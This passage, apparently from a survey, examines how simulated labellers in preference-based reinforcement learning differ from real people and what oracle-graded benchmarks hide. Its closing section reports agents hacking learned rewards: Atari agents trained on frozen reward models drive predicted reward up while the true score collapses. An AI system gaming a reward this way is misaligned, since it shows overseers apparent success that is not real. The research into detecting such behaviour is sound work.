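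So the wrong assumption often does little harm if the task has a fixed length or the labels settle what happens after the task ends. This suggests that methods developed with oracles may still work when people answer by regret. But a program that followed the regret model produced the labels in these experiments, and the delivery study found that people follow that model only loosely.

### What viewers expect of the agent

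Regret also assumes that the agent will behave perfectly after the clip ends, because $V^*$ is the value of a state to an agent that makes no mistakes. A viewer may not expect that. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but may be fatal for one who sometimes swerves, so a viewer who expects swerving should prefer the inland road even if the car in the clip stayed on the cliff road without difficulty.

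Their model keeps the structure of regret but replaces optimal behaviour with the behaviour the viewer expects from the agent. Two people who want the same thing can then give opposite labels because one thinks the agent is more capable than the other does.

To see whether people do this, Dandekar and colleagues showed participants pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed a faster style that would be dangerous if the car carried it out badly, and the other a slower, safer style. Before answering, one group watched a video of the car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. The researchers recruited 259 people and, after attention checks and balancing the groups, analysed 46 from each group.

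People who had seen the crash chose the safer clips more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The difference was small. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash leaned further towards safety would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person did. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis used only answers in which participants said they were extremely confident, so the size of the effect across all answers is unclear.

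After the video, participants also wrote comments on the car's driving, and a language model scored the comments. By these scores, participants who had seen the crash rated the car's abilities lower. This suggests that the videos changed what people believed about the car, though it does not rule out that watching a crash simply made them more cautious, whatever they thought of the car.

Dandekar and colleagues used simulated labels to test whether such beliefs matter for training. Their agent had to cross a grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200, and it moved at random some of the time. The simulated labeller assumed a rate of random moves for the agent, which could be wrong. When the agent moved at random half the time, training on labels that assumed the correct rate gave an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labels that assumed perfect control. Agents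 trained on the labels that assumed perfect control learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell. But when the agent moved at random only a tenth of the time, the labels that wrongly assumed perfect control gave the higher return, 3.1 against 1.5.

An oracle's labels don't depend on how well the agent is expected to perform, so it gives a pair of clips the same label at the start of training as at the end. A person might label the same pair differently after watching the agent fall over for an hour, because they may have come to expect less of it.

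### Comparing whole trajectories

A researcher who accepts the case for regret could build a simulated labeller that uses it, but calculating regret requires $V^*$. A computer can calculate $V^*$ exactly in a small grid, but $V^*$ is extremely hard to compute for a robot or a traffic system with continuous measurements and actions.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) avoided the problem by comparing whole trajectories instead of short clips. Their method uses preferences to correct a flawed reward function written by a person. They tested it on simulations of pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, and on a small grid world. In all four, a program generated the labels from each trajectory's total true reward, with Bradley-Terry noise.

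Using whole trajectories makes the choice between partial return and regret disappear. If two trajectories start in the same state, the first term of the regret formula is the same for both. If both run to the end of the episode, where no further reward is available, $V^*(s_{\text{end}})$ is 0 for both. What remains is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1) = \sum_t r_t^1 - \sum_t r_t^2,$$

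so the two models give every pair the same probability. This also requires a deterministic environment, because otherwise a trajectory can score well through luck and the general version of regret would discount the luck.

The drawback is that each label gives less information about any particular action. A trajectory in the insulin task has 5,760 steps, and a single preference between two trajectories reveals little about which doses made the difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the noise in their results, but they accepted a harder learning problem to avoid labels they considered unrealistic.

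It is less certain that the labels are realistic in other ways. The equivalence shows that someone who judged by regret would agree with someone who judged by partial return, but not that a person could watch two trajectories of several thousand steps and judge them by either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would use regret for full trajectories, since the human evidence comes from short clips. Their approach therefore avoids the doubtful assumption that people judge by partial return rather than regret, but it still assumes that people can judge full trajectories by one of the two, which none of these studies has tested.

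### When labeller and learner share the assumption

In the standard experiment, the oracle compares partial returns, and the learner is designed to assume that the labeller does so. If people judge by something else, both programs are wrong in the same way, and the results cannot reveal the error. In the goal example, the oracle labels the two clips a tie and the learner interprets that label correctly, but the experiment never records that a person would obviously prefer the first clip.

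The shared assumption also biases comparisons between algorithms. A learner designed for regret would wrongly infer from the oracle's tie that walking away from the goal is as good as walking towards it. It could score lower than a standard learner on a benchmark even if it would learn more from people.

Tests that favour regret can have the same weakness. Knox and colleagues generated 100 random versions of the delivery game and had each model learn from labels it had produced itself. Regret did better at every number of labels tested. They presented this as a measure of how well each model could do if people followed it perfectly, which is all such a test can measure.

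A more informative experiment uses one rule to produce the labels and a different one to interpret them, as Knox and colleagues did in their second paper. If an algorithm succeeds both with labels based on partial return and with labels based on regret, its success does not depend on which rule people's preferences follow. Outside small grids, an approximate $V^*$ might be enough to compute the regret labels. Researchers often train an agent on the true reward anyway, for comparison, and many training algorithms estimate the value of each state in the process.

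Some simulated labellers already use something close to regret. An early case was Wilson and colleagues' automated expert, which had a near-optimal target policy. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, labels for whole trajectories depend on total reward, but labels for single steps can depend on how good each action is in the state where the agent takes it. If "good" means the action's long-run value, this is equivalent to comparing the actions by regret.

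## How human error is simulated, and how it differs from real error

A labeller can have the right reward function and compare clips in the right way, yet still give a wrong answer. People press the wrong key, call close pairs a draw, refuse to choose between two useless clips, and sometimes judge a clip by how it ends. To make a simulated labeller do any of this, a researcher has to write it as a rule with a numerical parameter. The best-known set of such rules is in B-Pref, whose designers, Lee and colleagues, thought it unrealistic to evaluate algorithms only against a perfect teacher.

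### The B-Pref labeller, line by line

The program receives two segments of $H$ steps each and does the following.

1. It adds up the true rewards in each segment. If even the larger total is below the skip threshold, $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it discards the query, as a person might when neither clip shows anything desirable.
2. If the two totals differ by less than the equality threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it labels the pair a tie.
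3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random, using the probability below.
4. With probability $\epsilon$, the error rate, it reports the opposite of what it drew.

The probability in the third step is a Bradley-Terry formula with two extra settings:

$$P[\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^i, a_t^i)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^i, a_t^i)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^j, a_t^j)\right)}$$

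The rationality constant, $\beta$, controls how closely the labeller's choices follow the rewards. At $\beta = 0$ the labeller chooses at random, and in the limit of infinite $\beta$ it always picks the clip with the higher total. The discount, $\gamma$, makes the labeller short-sighted by giving earlier steps less weight. The last step of the clip counts in full, the one before it is weighted by $\gamma$, the one before that by $\gamma^2$, and so on.

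B-Pref's six standard labellers are the oracle and five versions of it, each with one setting changed. The two walkers from the earlier example show what the changes do. If speed is the only reward, walker A earns 1, 1, 1, 1 and walker B earns 3, 1.5, 0, 0, for totals of 4 and 4.5.

| Labeller | Changed setting | Answer for walkers A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none ($\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, all others 0) | B |
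| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | B 62% of the time, A 38% |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | B 90% of the time, A 10% |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | no answer if the threshold is above 4.5, otherwise B |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | a tie if the threshold is, say, 1; B if it is below 0.5 |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | A |

Myopic reverses the oracle's label because B's best steps come first, where the discount is heaviest. A's discounted total is $0.729 + 0.81 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.439$ and B's is $3 \times 0.729 + 1.5 \times 0.81 = 3.402$. Myopic keeps the oracle's infinite $\beta$, so it picks A every time even though the totals differ by just 0.037. If $\beta$ were 1, it would pick A only 51% of the time.

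Myopic's errors therefore differ in kind from those of Stoc and Mistake. Stoc and Mistake still favour the better clip on average, so a learner can recover the correct preferences given enough labels. Myopic consistently applies a different standard, which a learner will only learn more accurately with more labels. That standard is also quite extreme. In the 50-step clips that Lee and colleagues used for the walking tasks, a discount of 0.9 gives the last ten steps about 65% of the total weight, and the first step counts less than a hundredth as much as the last.

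The meaning of $\beta = 1$ depends on the units in which the designer happened to write the reward. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, Stoc would choose B 99% of the time, and if every reward were ten times smaller, it would choose B 51% of the time. The robot would look the same to a person in all three cases. Lee and colleagues noticed this problem with the two thresholds and tied them to the agent's performance:

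$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}},$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the agent's current average return. The threshold is thus a tenth of what the agent usually earns in a clip of that length. For an agent that earns 100 in a 1,000-step episode, the threshold for a 50-step clip is 0.5. Once the agent earns 600, it is 3, so a pair that received a clear label early in training may now count as a tie. They made no such adjustment to $\beta$, which is 1 for Stoc on every task.

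The skip rule also depends on rewards being mostly positive. In the earlier example with a reward of −1 for each step towards a goal, every clip has a negative total, so a labeller with a skip threshold of 0 would discard every query.

### Which errors hurt, and why ties can help

Lee and colleagues used the six labellers to compare two learning algorithms. PrefPPO, their version of the 2017 method, trains the agent with a newer algorithm. PEBBLE is an earlier method by three of the same researchers. It first lets the agent explore without labels, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. It also keeps the agent's past experience and recalculates the rewards whenever the reward model changes.

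PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks, especially those with robot arms. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal labellers, which never mark the worse clip as better. Both often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, and an error rate of 10% was enough to hurt performance.

On the four-legged robot, the harder of the two walking tasks, Skip and Equal even led to better results than the oracle. One plausible reason ties help is that the oracle always picks a winner, including when two clips are practically equal. Fitting that label makes the reward model exaggerate a trivial difference, whereas fitting a tie makes it give the clips about the same reward.

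One experiment compared ways of choosing which pairs to ask about. With 2,000 queries on the four-legged robot, PEBBLE learned most from pairs its reward model was uncertain about, even though the Equal labeller called more of those pairs ties. This is encouraging if people also say "equal" when they can't tell two clips apart. If they guess instead, a selection method that does well with Equal could collect the least reliable human answers.

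### The 10% that belongs to the learner

Christiano and colleagues (2017) assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, but they built this assumption into the learner rather than the simulated labeller. They replaced the predicted probability $\hat{P}$ with $0.9\hat{P} + 0.05$, so the reward model never gave either answer less than a 5% chance. The simulated labeller in the same experiments made no errors, and Lee and colleagues list the paper among those that used an ideal teacher.

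*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) describes the 10% as a mislabelling rate that the 2017 researchers implemented by switching labels. In fact, the learner in the oracle runs allowed for errors, but the oracle made none. Readers who relied on the 2025 account would wrongly conclude that those runs had shown some tolerance for wrong labels. They would also overestimate the error rate, because a random answer is right half the time. 10% random answers would mean 5% wrong ones, half the rate of B-Pref's Mistake labeller.

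Lee and colleagues tried a related defence, which they also credit to the 2017 paper. They softened the labels from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05 instead of adjusting the prediction, and trained PEBBLE on the two-legged walker with 500 queries answered by the Mistake labeller. The gains were marginal. This result is only weak evidence about the original formula, which prevents any single label from adding more than $-\log 0.05 \approx 3$ to the loss, however badly the label contradicts the reward model. Softened labels set no such limit, so a wrong label can still have a large effect on the model.

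### Errors that depend on the clips

The Mistake labeller gets an obvious pair wrong as often as a difficult one, which is hard to believe of a person. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers replaced the constant error rate with a function $N(\tau_1, \tau_2)$, the probability of reversing the correct label for that particular pair. They compared uniform errors, for which $N$ is the same everywhere, with several alternatives:

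- Similarity noise falls mainly on pairs of clips that are alike. One version measures the distance between the clips' raw states and actions, and another first compresses each clip into a shorter list of numbers with a neural network.
- Magnitude noise falls on pairs that differ greatly in the size of the joint torques, on the theory that large torques make a robot look unstable and confuse the viewer. For the robot arms, the researchers used the displacement of the arm's tip instead.
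- Margin noise falls on pairs for which the learner's own reward model predicts nearly equal returns.
- Hybrid noise combines margin noise with similarity or magnitude noise.
- Adversarial noise falls where the wrong label best fits what the reward model already predicts. The researchers treated it as hypothetical, because producing it requires the true labels.

Three of the tasks involved controlling a two-legged walker, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged walker. The other three used a robot arm to hammer, press a button or sweep an object into a hole. The researchers reversed 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the labels and ran each combination five times.

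The main learner was RIME, a 2024 method for detecting wrong labels. RIME keeps labels that roughly match the reward model's predictions and reverses those that strongly contradict them. It measures the mismatch as the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gives to the label. If the reward model gives the first clip a 95% chance of winning and the label marks the second clip as the winner, the mismatch is 3.0, which RIME can easily detect. If the reward model gives the first clip only a 52% chance, a wrong label produces a mismatch of 0.73 and a correct one 0.65. Errors on close pairs are therefore very hard for RIME to detect.

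At an error rate of 30%, RIME's average returns on the walking and running tasks were:

| Type of error | Two-legged walker | HalfCheetah | Four-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similarity (raw distance) | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Magnitude | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Margin | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Margin and similarity (raw distance) | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Errors that depended on the clips did more harm than uniform errors on two of the robots and less on the third. Across all eight alternatives on these three robots, they gave a lower average return than uniform errors in 20 of 24 comparisons at an error rate of 10%, 11 at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. On the robot arms, they were worse in all 15 comparisons at 10%. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers also tuned the mixture of margin and magnitude noise separately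 for each robot and error rate, whereas uniform noise has nothing to tune.

Raw similarity noise, perhaps the most natural model of human error, could be quite mild. With 40% of labels reversed, the two-legged walker still earned an average return of 360, compared with 120 under uniform errors. Similar clips usually deserve similar rewards, so confusing them does less harm to the reward model. Margin noise is harder to interpret as human error, because labellers don't know which pairs of clips the reward model gives similar scores. It would describe their errors only if they had trouble with those same pairs.

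The researchers then compared RIME with three methods that do not try to find wrong labels: PEBBLE; RUNE, which uses the reward model's uncertainty to guide exploration; and SURF, which uses the reward model to label extra pairs. They say that RIME was not the best method in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on the two-legged walker and 56% on the four-legged one. Their published average final returns give lower figures of 86%, 46% and 29% for errors that depend on the clips, excluding adversarial errors.

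Other methods still beat RIME often enough to matter, and occasionally RIME failed almost completely. On HalfCheetah, with 40% of labels wrong under the mixture of margin and raw similarity noise, its average return was almost zero, compared with 280 for PEBBLE and 240 for RUNE. With the same share of uniform errors, RIME had the highest average of the four methods. Someone relying on a benchmark with only uniform errors would have chosen the wrong method for a labeller who errs on close, similar pairs.

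The researchers also tested whether language models make this kind of error. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, to compare pairs of still images from two tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart. The smallest model mislabelled 46% of pairs, but an agent trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained with the same share of uniform errors. The researchers attribute this difference to the model's errors being mostly on nearly identical images. The two larger models had error rates of 7% and 1%, and there the uniform errors did less damage. In the other task, moving a football into a goal with a robot arm, even the largest model was wrong 30% of the time, and none of the agents solved the task. In one example, the model described the ball as out of view when it was already in the goal.

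The researchers conclude that these models' errors resemble similarity noise. The evidence is thin, since they ran each of the larger models only once and illustrate the link with examples without reporting how the error rate changes with similarity. They ran no user study, so whether people err in the same way is still unknown.

The kind of error also matters in practice. In a further test on the two-legged walker, the researchers assumed they knew that the labeller made similarity errors, and they either gave less weight to labels for similar pairs or ignored them. When they also knew the error rate, this consistently beat RIME. The method is simple, but it requires knowing what kind of mistakes the labeller makes.

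### What real labellers do

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) provides some evidence about human inconsistency. It analysed feedback from 50 people who had each watched an agent learn three visual games and rated it continuously from −1 to 1. The sessions lasted five minutes for bowling and ten minutes each for a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. People rated a single agent live, so their ratings do not directly show how they would compare two clips.

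To check for consistency, Ji and Chen used a pretrained image model to convert sequences of three images into lists of numbers, then drew a map for each person with similar sequences close together. Neighbouring points often had very different ratings, although the pattern was weaker in bowling. Ji and Chen also picked out pairs of nearly identical sequences from different times in one person's sessions, and these too had very different ratings.

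Ji and Chen attribute the inconsistency to people's standards changing as the agent learns. An evaluator may at first reward any attempt to explore, but later give the same wandering a low rating because they expect the agent to head for the treasure. That seems likely, but the three maps aren't enough to establish it because they leave out what the evaluator saw beforehand. The ratings could also differ because entering an empty room for the first time is better play than entering it for the fifth. Ji and Chen do not report a rate of inconsistency that a simulated labeller could reproduce.

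Their training results offer some indirect support. They assumed that a person's standard stays roughly constant for five seconds, and turned the ratings within each five-second window into pairwise preferences, treating differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties. The agents did worse with comparisons across the whole session, and also without the allowance for ties.

The quality of the feedback varied from person to person. When Ji and Chen used feedback only from the 15 people with the best scores on a set of cognitive tests, the pairwise method beat the older approach of predicting the ratings directly in all three games. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than the older approach in the treasure hunt. Another version trained one reward model per person and judged each pair by a vote among the 50 models. It did well with either group, and in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek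 it beat a reward that experts had designed.

None of B-Pref's six labellers behaves quite like this. Skip and Equal come closest because their thresholds rise as the agent improves, but this only changes which pairs get an answer. When Skip and Equal name a winner, their standard for choosing it never changes. B-Pref's tests also use one labeller at a time, so they don't simulate disagreement between people.

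Ji and Chen mention fatigue and lapses of attention as further sources of error but do not measure them. A person's error rate would presumably rise as they tire during a session, whereas $\epsilon$ stays constant. A simulated labeller also answers instantly. A person rating a moving agent reacts a moment late, so the rating may be attached to the wrong behaviour. A person who answers queries in batches may leave the agent training on an outdated reward model.

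Misunderstanding is different again because it produces the same error each time. If a labeller makes independent errors 10% of the time, asking about the same pair three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to 2.8%. But if the labeller thinks the robot is supposed to walk left, all three answers will be wrong. The number of people who did badly on the rules test in Knox and colleagues' delivery study suggests that misunderstanding may be common, at least among casual participants. The researchers excluded these people, which made the data cleaner but also removed a kind of error that a labelling project would have to deal with.

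### Simulated ratings, demonstrations and corrections

Comparisons are only one way for a person to teach an agent, and each of the others needs its own simulated errors. Metz and colleagues simulated six types of feedback for ten tasks in walking, robot-arm control and driving:

- For ratings, a program divided the range of clip returns into ten equal bands and gave each clip a score from 1 to 10.
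- For comparisons, it chose the clip with the higher return and left out pairs that were nearly equal.
- For demonstrations, an agent already trained on the true reward showed what to do from a given state.
- For corrections, the program paired a clip with the trained agent's attempt from the same starting point, and kept the pair only if the attempt earned more.
- For descriptions, it grouped similar combinations of state and action and reported the average reward of each group.
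- For descriptive preferences, it compared two of these groups.

The program drew random errors from a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at the ends of the permitted range. It added them to the ratings and to the rewards behind the descriptions, and for demonstrations it disturbed the recorded states and actions. For comparisons, it disturbed the underlying rewards and then recalculated the labels, so most of the errors fell on pairs with similar rewards. This method is more lifelike than B-Pref's Mistake labeller and much like its Stoc labeller.

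Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results without errors, and they held up better than ratings and comparisons as noise increased. Moderate noise sometimes even improved the trained agent, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the errors kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences, which would fit B-Pref's result with ties.

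The experiment is not enough to conclude that people should describe behaviour instead of comparing it, because it used the same noise level for every type of feedback. An error of two points on a ten-point scale and a disturbance of a robot's joint angles have no common unit, and whether they are equally likely depends on what people find difficult. Each simulated description also gives the exact average reward for a cluster of joint positions and torques, which no person could state. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice and encourage studies with people to find appropriate noise levels for each type of feedback.

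### B-Pref's errors for one clip at a time

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* introduces PREC, a method that asks for even simpler feedback. A person watches one clip and calls it good or bad. The researchers simulated 30 users who cared to different degrees about three qualities, such as stability, steady direction and keeping to a target speed. Each user scored a clip from 0 to 1 as a weighted average of the three, and called it good if the score was above 0.5.

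B-Pref's errors can't be applied directly to this format, because two of its rules compare clips and here each clip is labelled on its own. The researchers adapted all five error types and applied one at random to each label. They tested two intensities, which altered 16% and 28% of the labels. PREC sorts users into a few groups with similar preferences and trains one reward model per group. At both intensities, it largely kept its advantage over other methods in users' average satisfaction and in that of the least satisfied 30%.

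The experiment draws a new type of error for each label, so a simulated user can be short-sighted about one clip, careless about the next and undecided about the third. A short-sighted person, by contrast, is short-sighted about every clip. Redrawing the error makes consistent biases more like random noise, which is the kind of error that pooling labels from many users reduces best. A harder test would give each user the same type of error for every label. PREC might then group users who make the same mistake, even if they want different things.

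### Where the numbers come from

The designers of these labellers chose the error settings without fitting them to human answers. Lee and colleagues cite no human measurements for a $\beta$ of 1, a discount of 0.9 or an error rate of 10%, and they caution that perhaps none of their labellers exactly matches real behaviour. The error rates of 10 to 40% in the study of feature-dependent noise follow earlier tests of robustness. Metz and colleagues leave fitting their simulated errors to human experiments for future work, and PREC's developers plan to extend it to real preferences.

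The scaling factor that Knox and colleagues fitted to people's choices in the delivery game serves the same purpose as $\beta$ and is the closest thing to a fitted setting. But $\beta$ depends on the units of reward, so the value does not transfer directly to a walking robot.

Researchers could estimate some of the other settings, without knowing a person's true reward function, by showing the person the same pair twice. If the person errs independently at a rate $\epsilon$, the two answers will differ with probability $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$, which is 18% for B-Pref's rate of 10%. Repeating pairs at different points in a session could also show whether people become less reliable as they tire, and repeating both easy and difficult pairs would test the idea behind similarity noise. This method can't detect a misunderstanding, though, because a person who has the task backwards may give the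 same wrong answer both times.

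## What success against a simulated labeller shows, and which failures it hides

Whatever errors a simulated labeller makes, the researcher who built it knows the rule behind its answers and can use that rule to mark the trained agent. The usual mark is the normalised return, which Lee and colleagues define as

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the agent trained on preferences}}{\text{average return of an agent trained on the true reward}}.$$

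Suppose an agent trained directly on the true reward averages 900 points an episode, and an agent trained on 500 oracle labels averages 720. The second agent's normalised return is 720/900, or 0.8. If it averages 855 with 1,000 labels, its normalised return rises to 0.95. The researcher can then plot how performance grows with the number of labels.

### Reading the ratio

The agent in the denominator is rarely perfect, so the ratio can exceed 1. Ibarz and colleagues published average Atari scores from which the ratio can be calculated. Their preference-trained agents learned from 6,800 oracle labels, recorded human play, and extra automatically generated labels that ranked the recorded play above the agent's early attempts.

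| Game | Trained on preferences | Trained on the true score | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 11 | 1.73 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 1.22 |
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 0.79 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 0.65 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 0.64 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 0.62 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 0.33 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 0.27 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 0.04 |

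Ibarz and colleagues warn that an agent trained on labels is not directly comparable to one trained on the score. The labels covered at most 340,000 of the first agent's 50 million steps, or less than 1%, whereas the second agent saw the score at every step.

The ratio also depends on the reward function's zero point. In Walker2D, a robot that stands still for a whole episode earns half as much as one that walks at a metre per second, so its normalised return is 0.5 if the walking robot is the comparison. Under the formula that multiplies posture by speed, it would be 0. When both returns are negative, an agent that performs worse than the comparison gets a ratio above 1. A Pong agent that averages −4, for example, has a normalised return of 2 when compared with one that averages −2.

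For their summary across games, Ibarz and colleagues therefore used a different scale, where 0 is a random policy's score and 1 is the best score from any set-up they tested. This scale handles negative scores, but its top depends on which methods are compared.

Averaging over runs can also hide failures. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms because one unusual run cannot decide the outcome, but the interquartile mean also barely moves if two runs in ten collapse. The paper's appendix gives ordinary means as well. Someone paying people for labels may be able to afford only one run, and would want to know how likely it is to collapse.

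### One rule for labelling and grading

To measure success, Christiano and colleagues reasoned that if a reward function generates a person's preferences, an agent that has learned those preferences should earn a high total reward by that function. With an oracle, a reward function generates the preferences by construction. When nobody has a reward function, which is where they said their method would be useful in practice, they could only ask a person to judge the agent's behaviour.

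A high normalised return therefore means that the agent has recovered the rule, but it doesn't show whether anyone would like the behaviour. With the earlier reward formula that produced a duck walk, a preference-trained agent would score 1.0 if it waddled as well as an agent trained directly on that formula. This score would be calculated correctly, without anyone having to look at the robot.

Lee and colleagues made a partial exception for their two robot-arm tasks. They generated the labels from a reward for progress but graded the results by the share of attempts that met the benchmark's definition of success. This is a better test than using one rule for both, because an arm that collected reward by hovering near a button without pressing it would fail. But both measures come from the same benchmark and simulator, and neither would detect movements that would alarm a bystander.

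### What recovering the rule establishes

Ibarz and colleagues list four reasons why an agent trained on preferences might get a poor score:

1. The reward model fails to fit the labels.
2. The agent fails to maximise the reward model's output.
3. The labeller makes mistakes.
4. The labeller wants something other than what the score measures.

An error-free oracle removes the last two, so a poor result must come from the learning system. To separate the first two, the researchers plotted the learned reward against the true one over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. A perfect reward model would put every point on a straight line. In most games the models trained on oracle labels came reasonably close, which suggested the fitting had worked.

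In Enduro, a racing game, the reward model's loss was more than four times the lowest value possible, yet the agent played well. Points accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so the oracle labels one clip as better even when the two differ by a single point. The reward model ignored many of these tiny differences and learned to recognise important events such as crashes. A researcher who looked only at how well the model predicted labels would have considered it a failure.

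Seaquest, with the lowest ratio in the table, shows a limit of comparisons themselves. The agent, which controls a submarine, never learned to surface because the extra time for shooting enemies made up for the small penalty that replaced the end of an episode. Comparisons also convey the size of a reward badly. Clips worth 11 and 100 points get the same label when compared with a clip worth 10, so the reward model needs other pairs that connect the two amounts to learn the difference. In Seaquest, the labels did not convey how much more bringing divers to the surface was worth than shooting enemies. People's comparisons would have the same limitation, so this finding probably carries over.

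The test is also good for measuring how many labels a method needs and how steady its results are. On the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that training with 700 oracle labels nearly matched training on the true reward, and that training with 1,400 slightly beat it, perhaps because the learned reward also credited behaviour that usually leads to reward. Training on a learned reward gave similar average performance but varied more between runs.

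Researchers can also change one component and keep everything else the same. Lee and colleagues compared three ways to schedule a fixed number of queries: evenly, mostly early and mostly late. The choice made little difference in most tasks. They also tried choosing pairs to cover as many different kinds of behaviour as possible, which did no better than choosing at random and took longer.

Such results can depend on the task and the learning algorithm. Choosing pairs on which several reward models disagree helped in B-Pref but sometimes hurt in the 2017 experiments. Ibarz and colleagues found that it brought no improvement in Atari and slowed training, so they dropped it. All three groups used oracle labels for these tests, so differences between human labellers cannot explain the different results.

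Some design questions can only be answered by testing with people. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips taught the reward model more per comparison but less per frame. An oracle scores long and short clips equally quickly, so with an oracle there is no reason to stop lengthening clips until the extra frames stop helping. People took a while to understand even very short clips, but for longer clips their evaluation time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true, which they could identify only by timing people.

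### Settings tuned for each task

A preference-learning algorithm has many hyperparameters, which are settings a researcher fixes before training, such as how fast its networks learn and how often it requests labels. Lee and colleagues optimised all of them separately for each task. The learning rate for PEBBLE's agent was five times higher on the two-legged walker than on the four-legged robot, and feedback sessions came every 20,000 steps on the walker and every 30,000 on the four-legged robot. For PrefPPO on the robot arms, they chose among 20 combinations of four intervals between sessions and five numbers of queries per session.

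They do not state what measure they used to choose the settings. The obvious candidates are the true return and the success rate, which they also used to grade the agents. If they used those, the true reward helped choose the settings as well as generate the labels and grade the results. The label count would then understate how much information about the true reward the method needs, because some of it came through the choice of settings. An algorithm that works only after careful tuning would also look as good as one that works with almost any settings.

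A team with human labellers cannot tune this way, because it has no true return to compare. It could have people judge the agent from each trial run, but every run also needs its own labels, since different settings produce different behaviour. Trying all 20 combinations once, at 10,000 labels a run (the smaller of PEBBLE's label budgets on the robot arms), would take 200,000 labels. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, that is about 200 hours of labelling for one task.

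Some tuning is possible with labels alone. Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the labels to check the reward model, and adjusted it during training to keep its loss on those labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times its loss on the rest. This works just as well with human answers, but it checks the reward model only on the kind of behaviour that people have already seen, not on what the agent will do next.

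For the agent, they took settings that were known to work in ordinary reinforcement learning and changed only the one that controls how much the robots explore. They then kept the same settings for new behaviours such as the backflip, for which they had no reward function. A team without a true reward could likewise tune on tasks where the reward is known and then keep those settings fixed. A benchmark could imitate this by tuning on some tasks and grading on others.

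### Reward hacking that an oracle can expose

Access to the true reward is most useful when the agent learns to exploit the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues tested for this by freezing the reward model from the most successful run of each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. Although the frozen model had already been trained on a full set of labels, the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning alongside them. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

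In those three games, the reward model's predictions rose during training while the actual score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model overrated. The researchers plotted one run per game, so the curves show that this can happen but not how often. They suggest that timing is part of the cause. The learned reward usually followed the true one well over 1,000 steps but less accurately over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment.

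Without the game score, only the rising curve would have been visible, and the run would have looked like a success.

A related mistake caused the endless Pong rallies mentioned earlier. Christiano and colleagues had collected all the labels at the start of training, and they attribute the failure to the agent's behaviour changing afterwards. An untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably contained much more evidence about losing than about winning.

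The result for the frozen models is more surprising, because their labels came from an entire successful run. But those labels covered the old agent's behaviour, and the new agent did things they didn't cover. In both experiments, the reward model was reliable only for behaviour close to what the labeller had judged.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. If labelling continues, exploits start to appear in the clips, where the labeller can mark them down. They concluded that keeping a human in the loop is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari. The evidence for this seems to come mainly from the oracle, since the setups with human labels were run only once, which left no way to pick the most successful run. The oracle reads the score, so it catches every exploit that shows up in a clip as a loss of points, while a person catches an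 exploit only if it looks wrong.

### Behaviour that only looks successful

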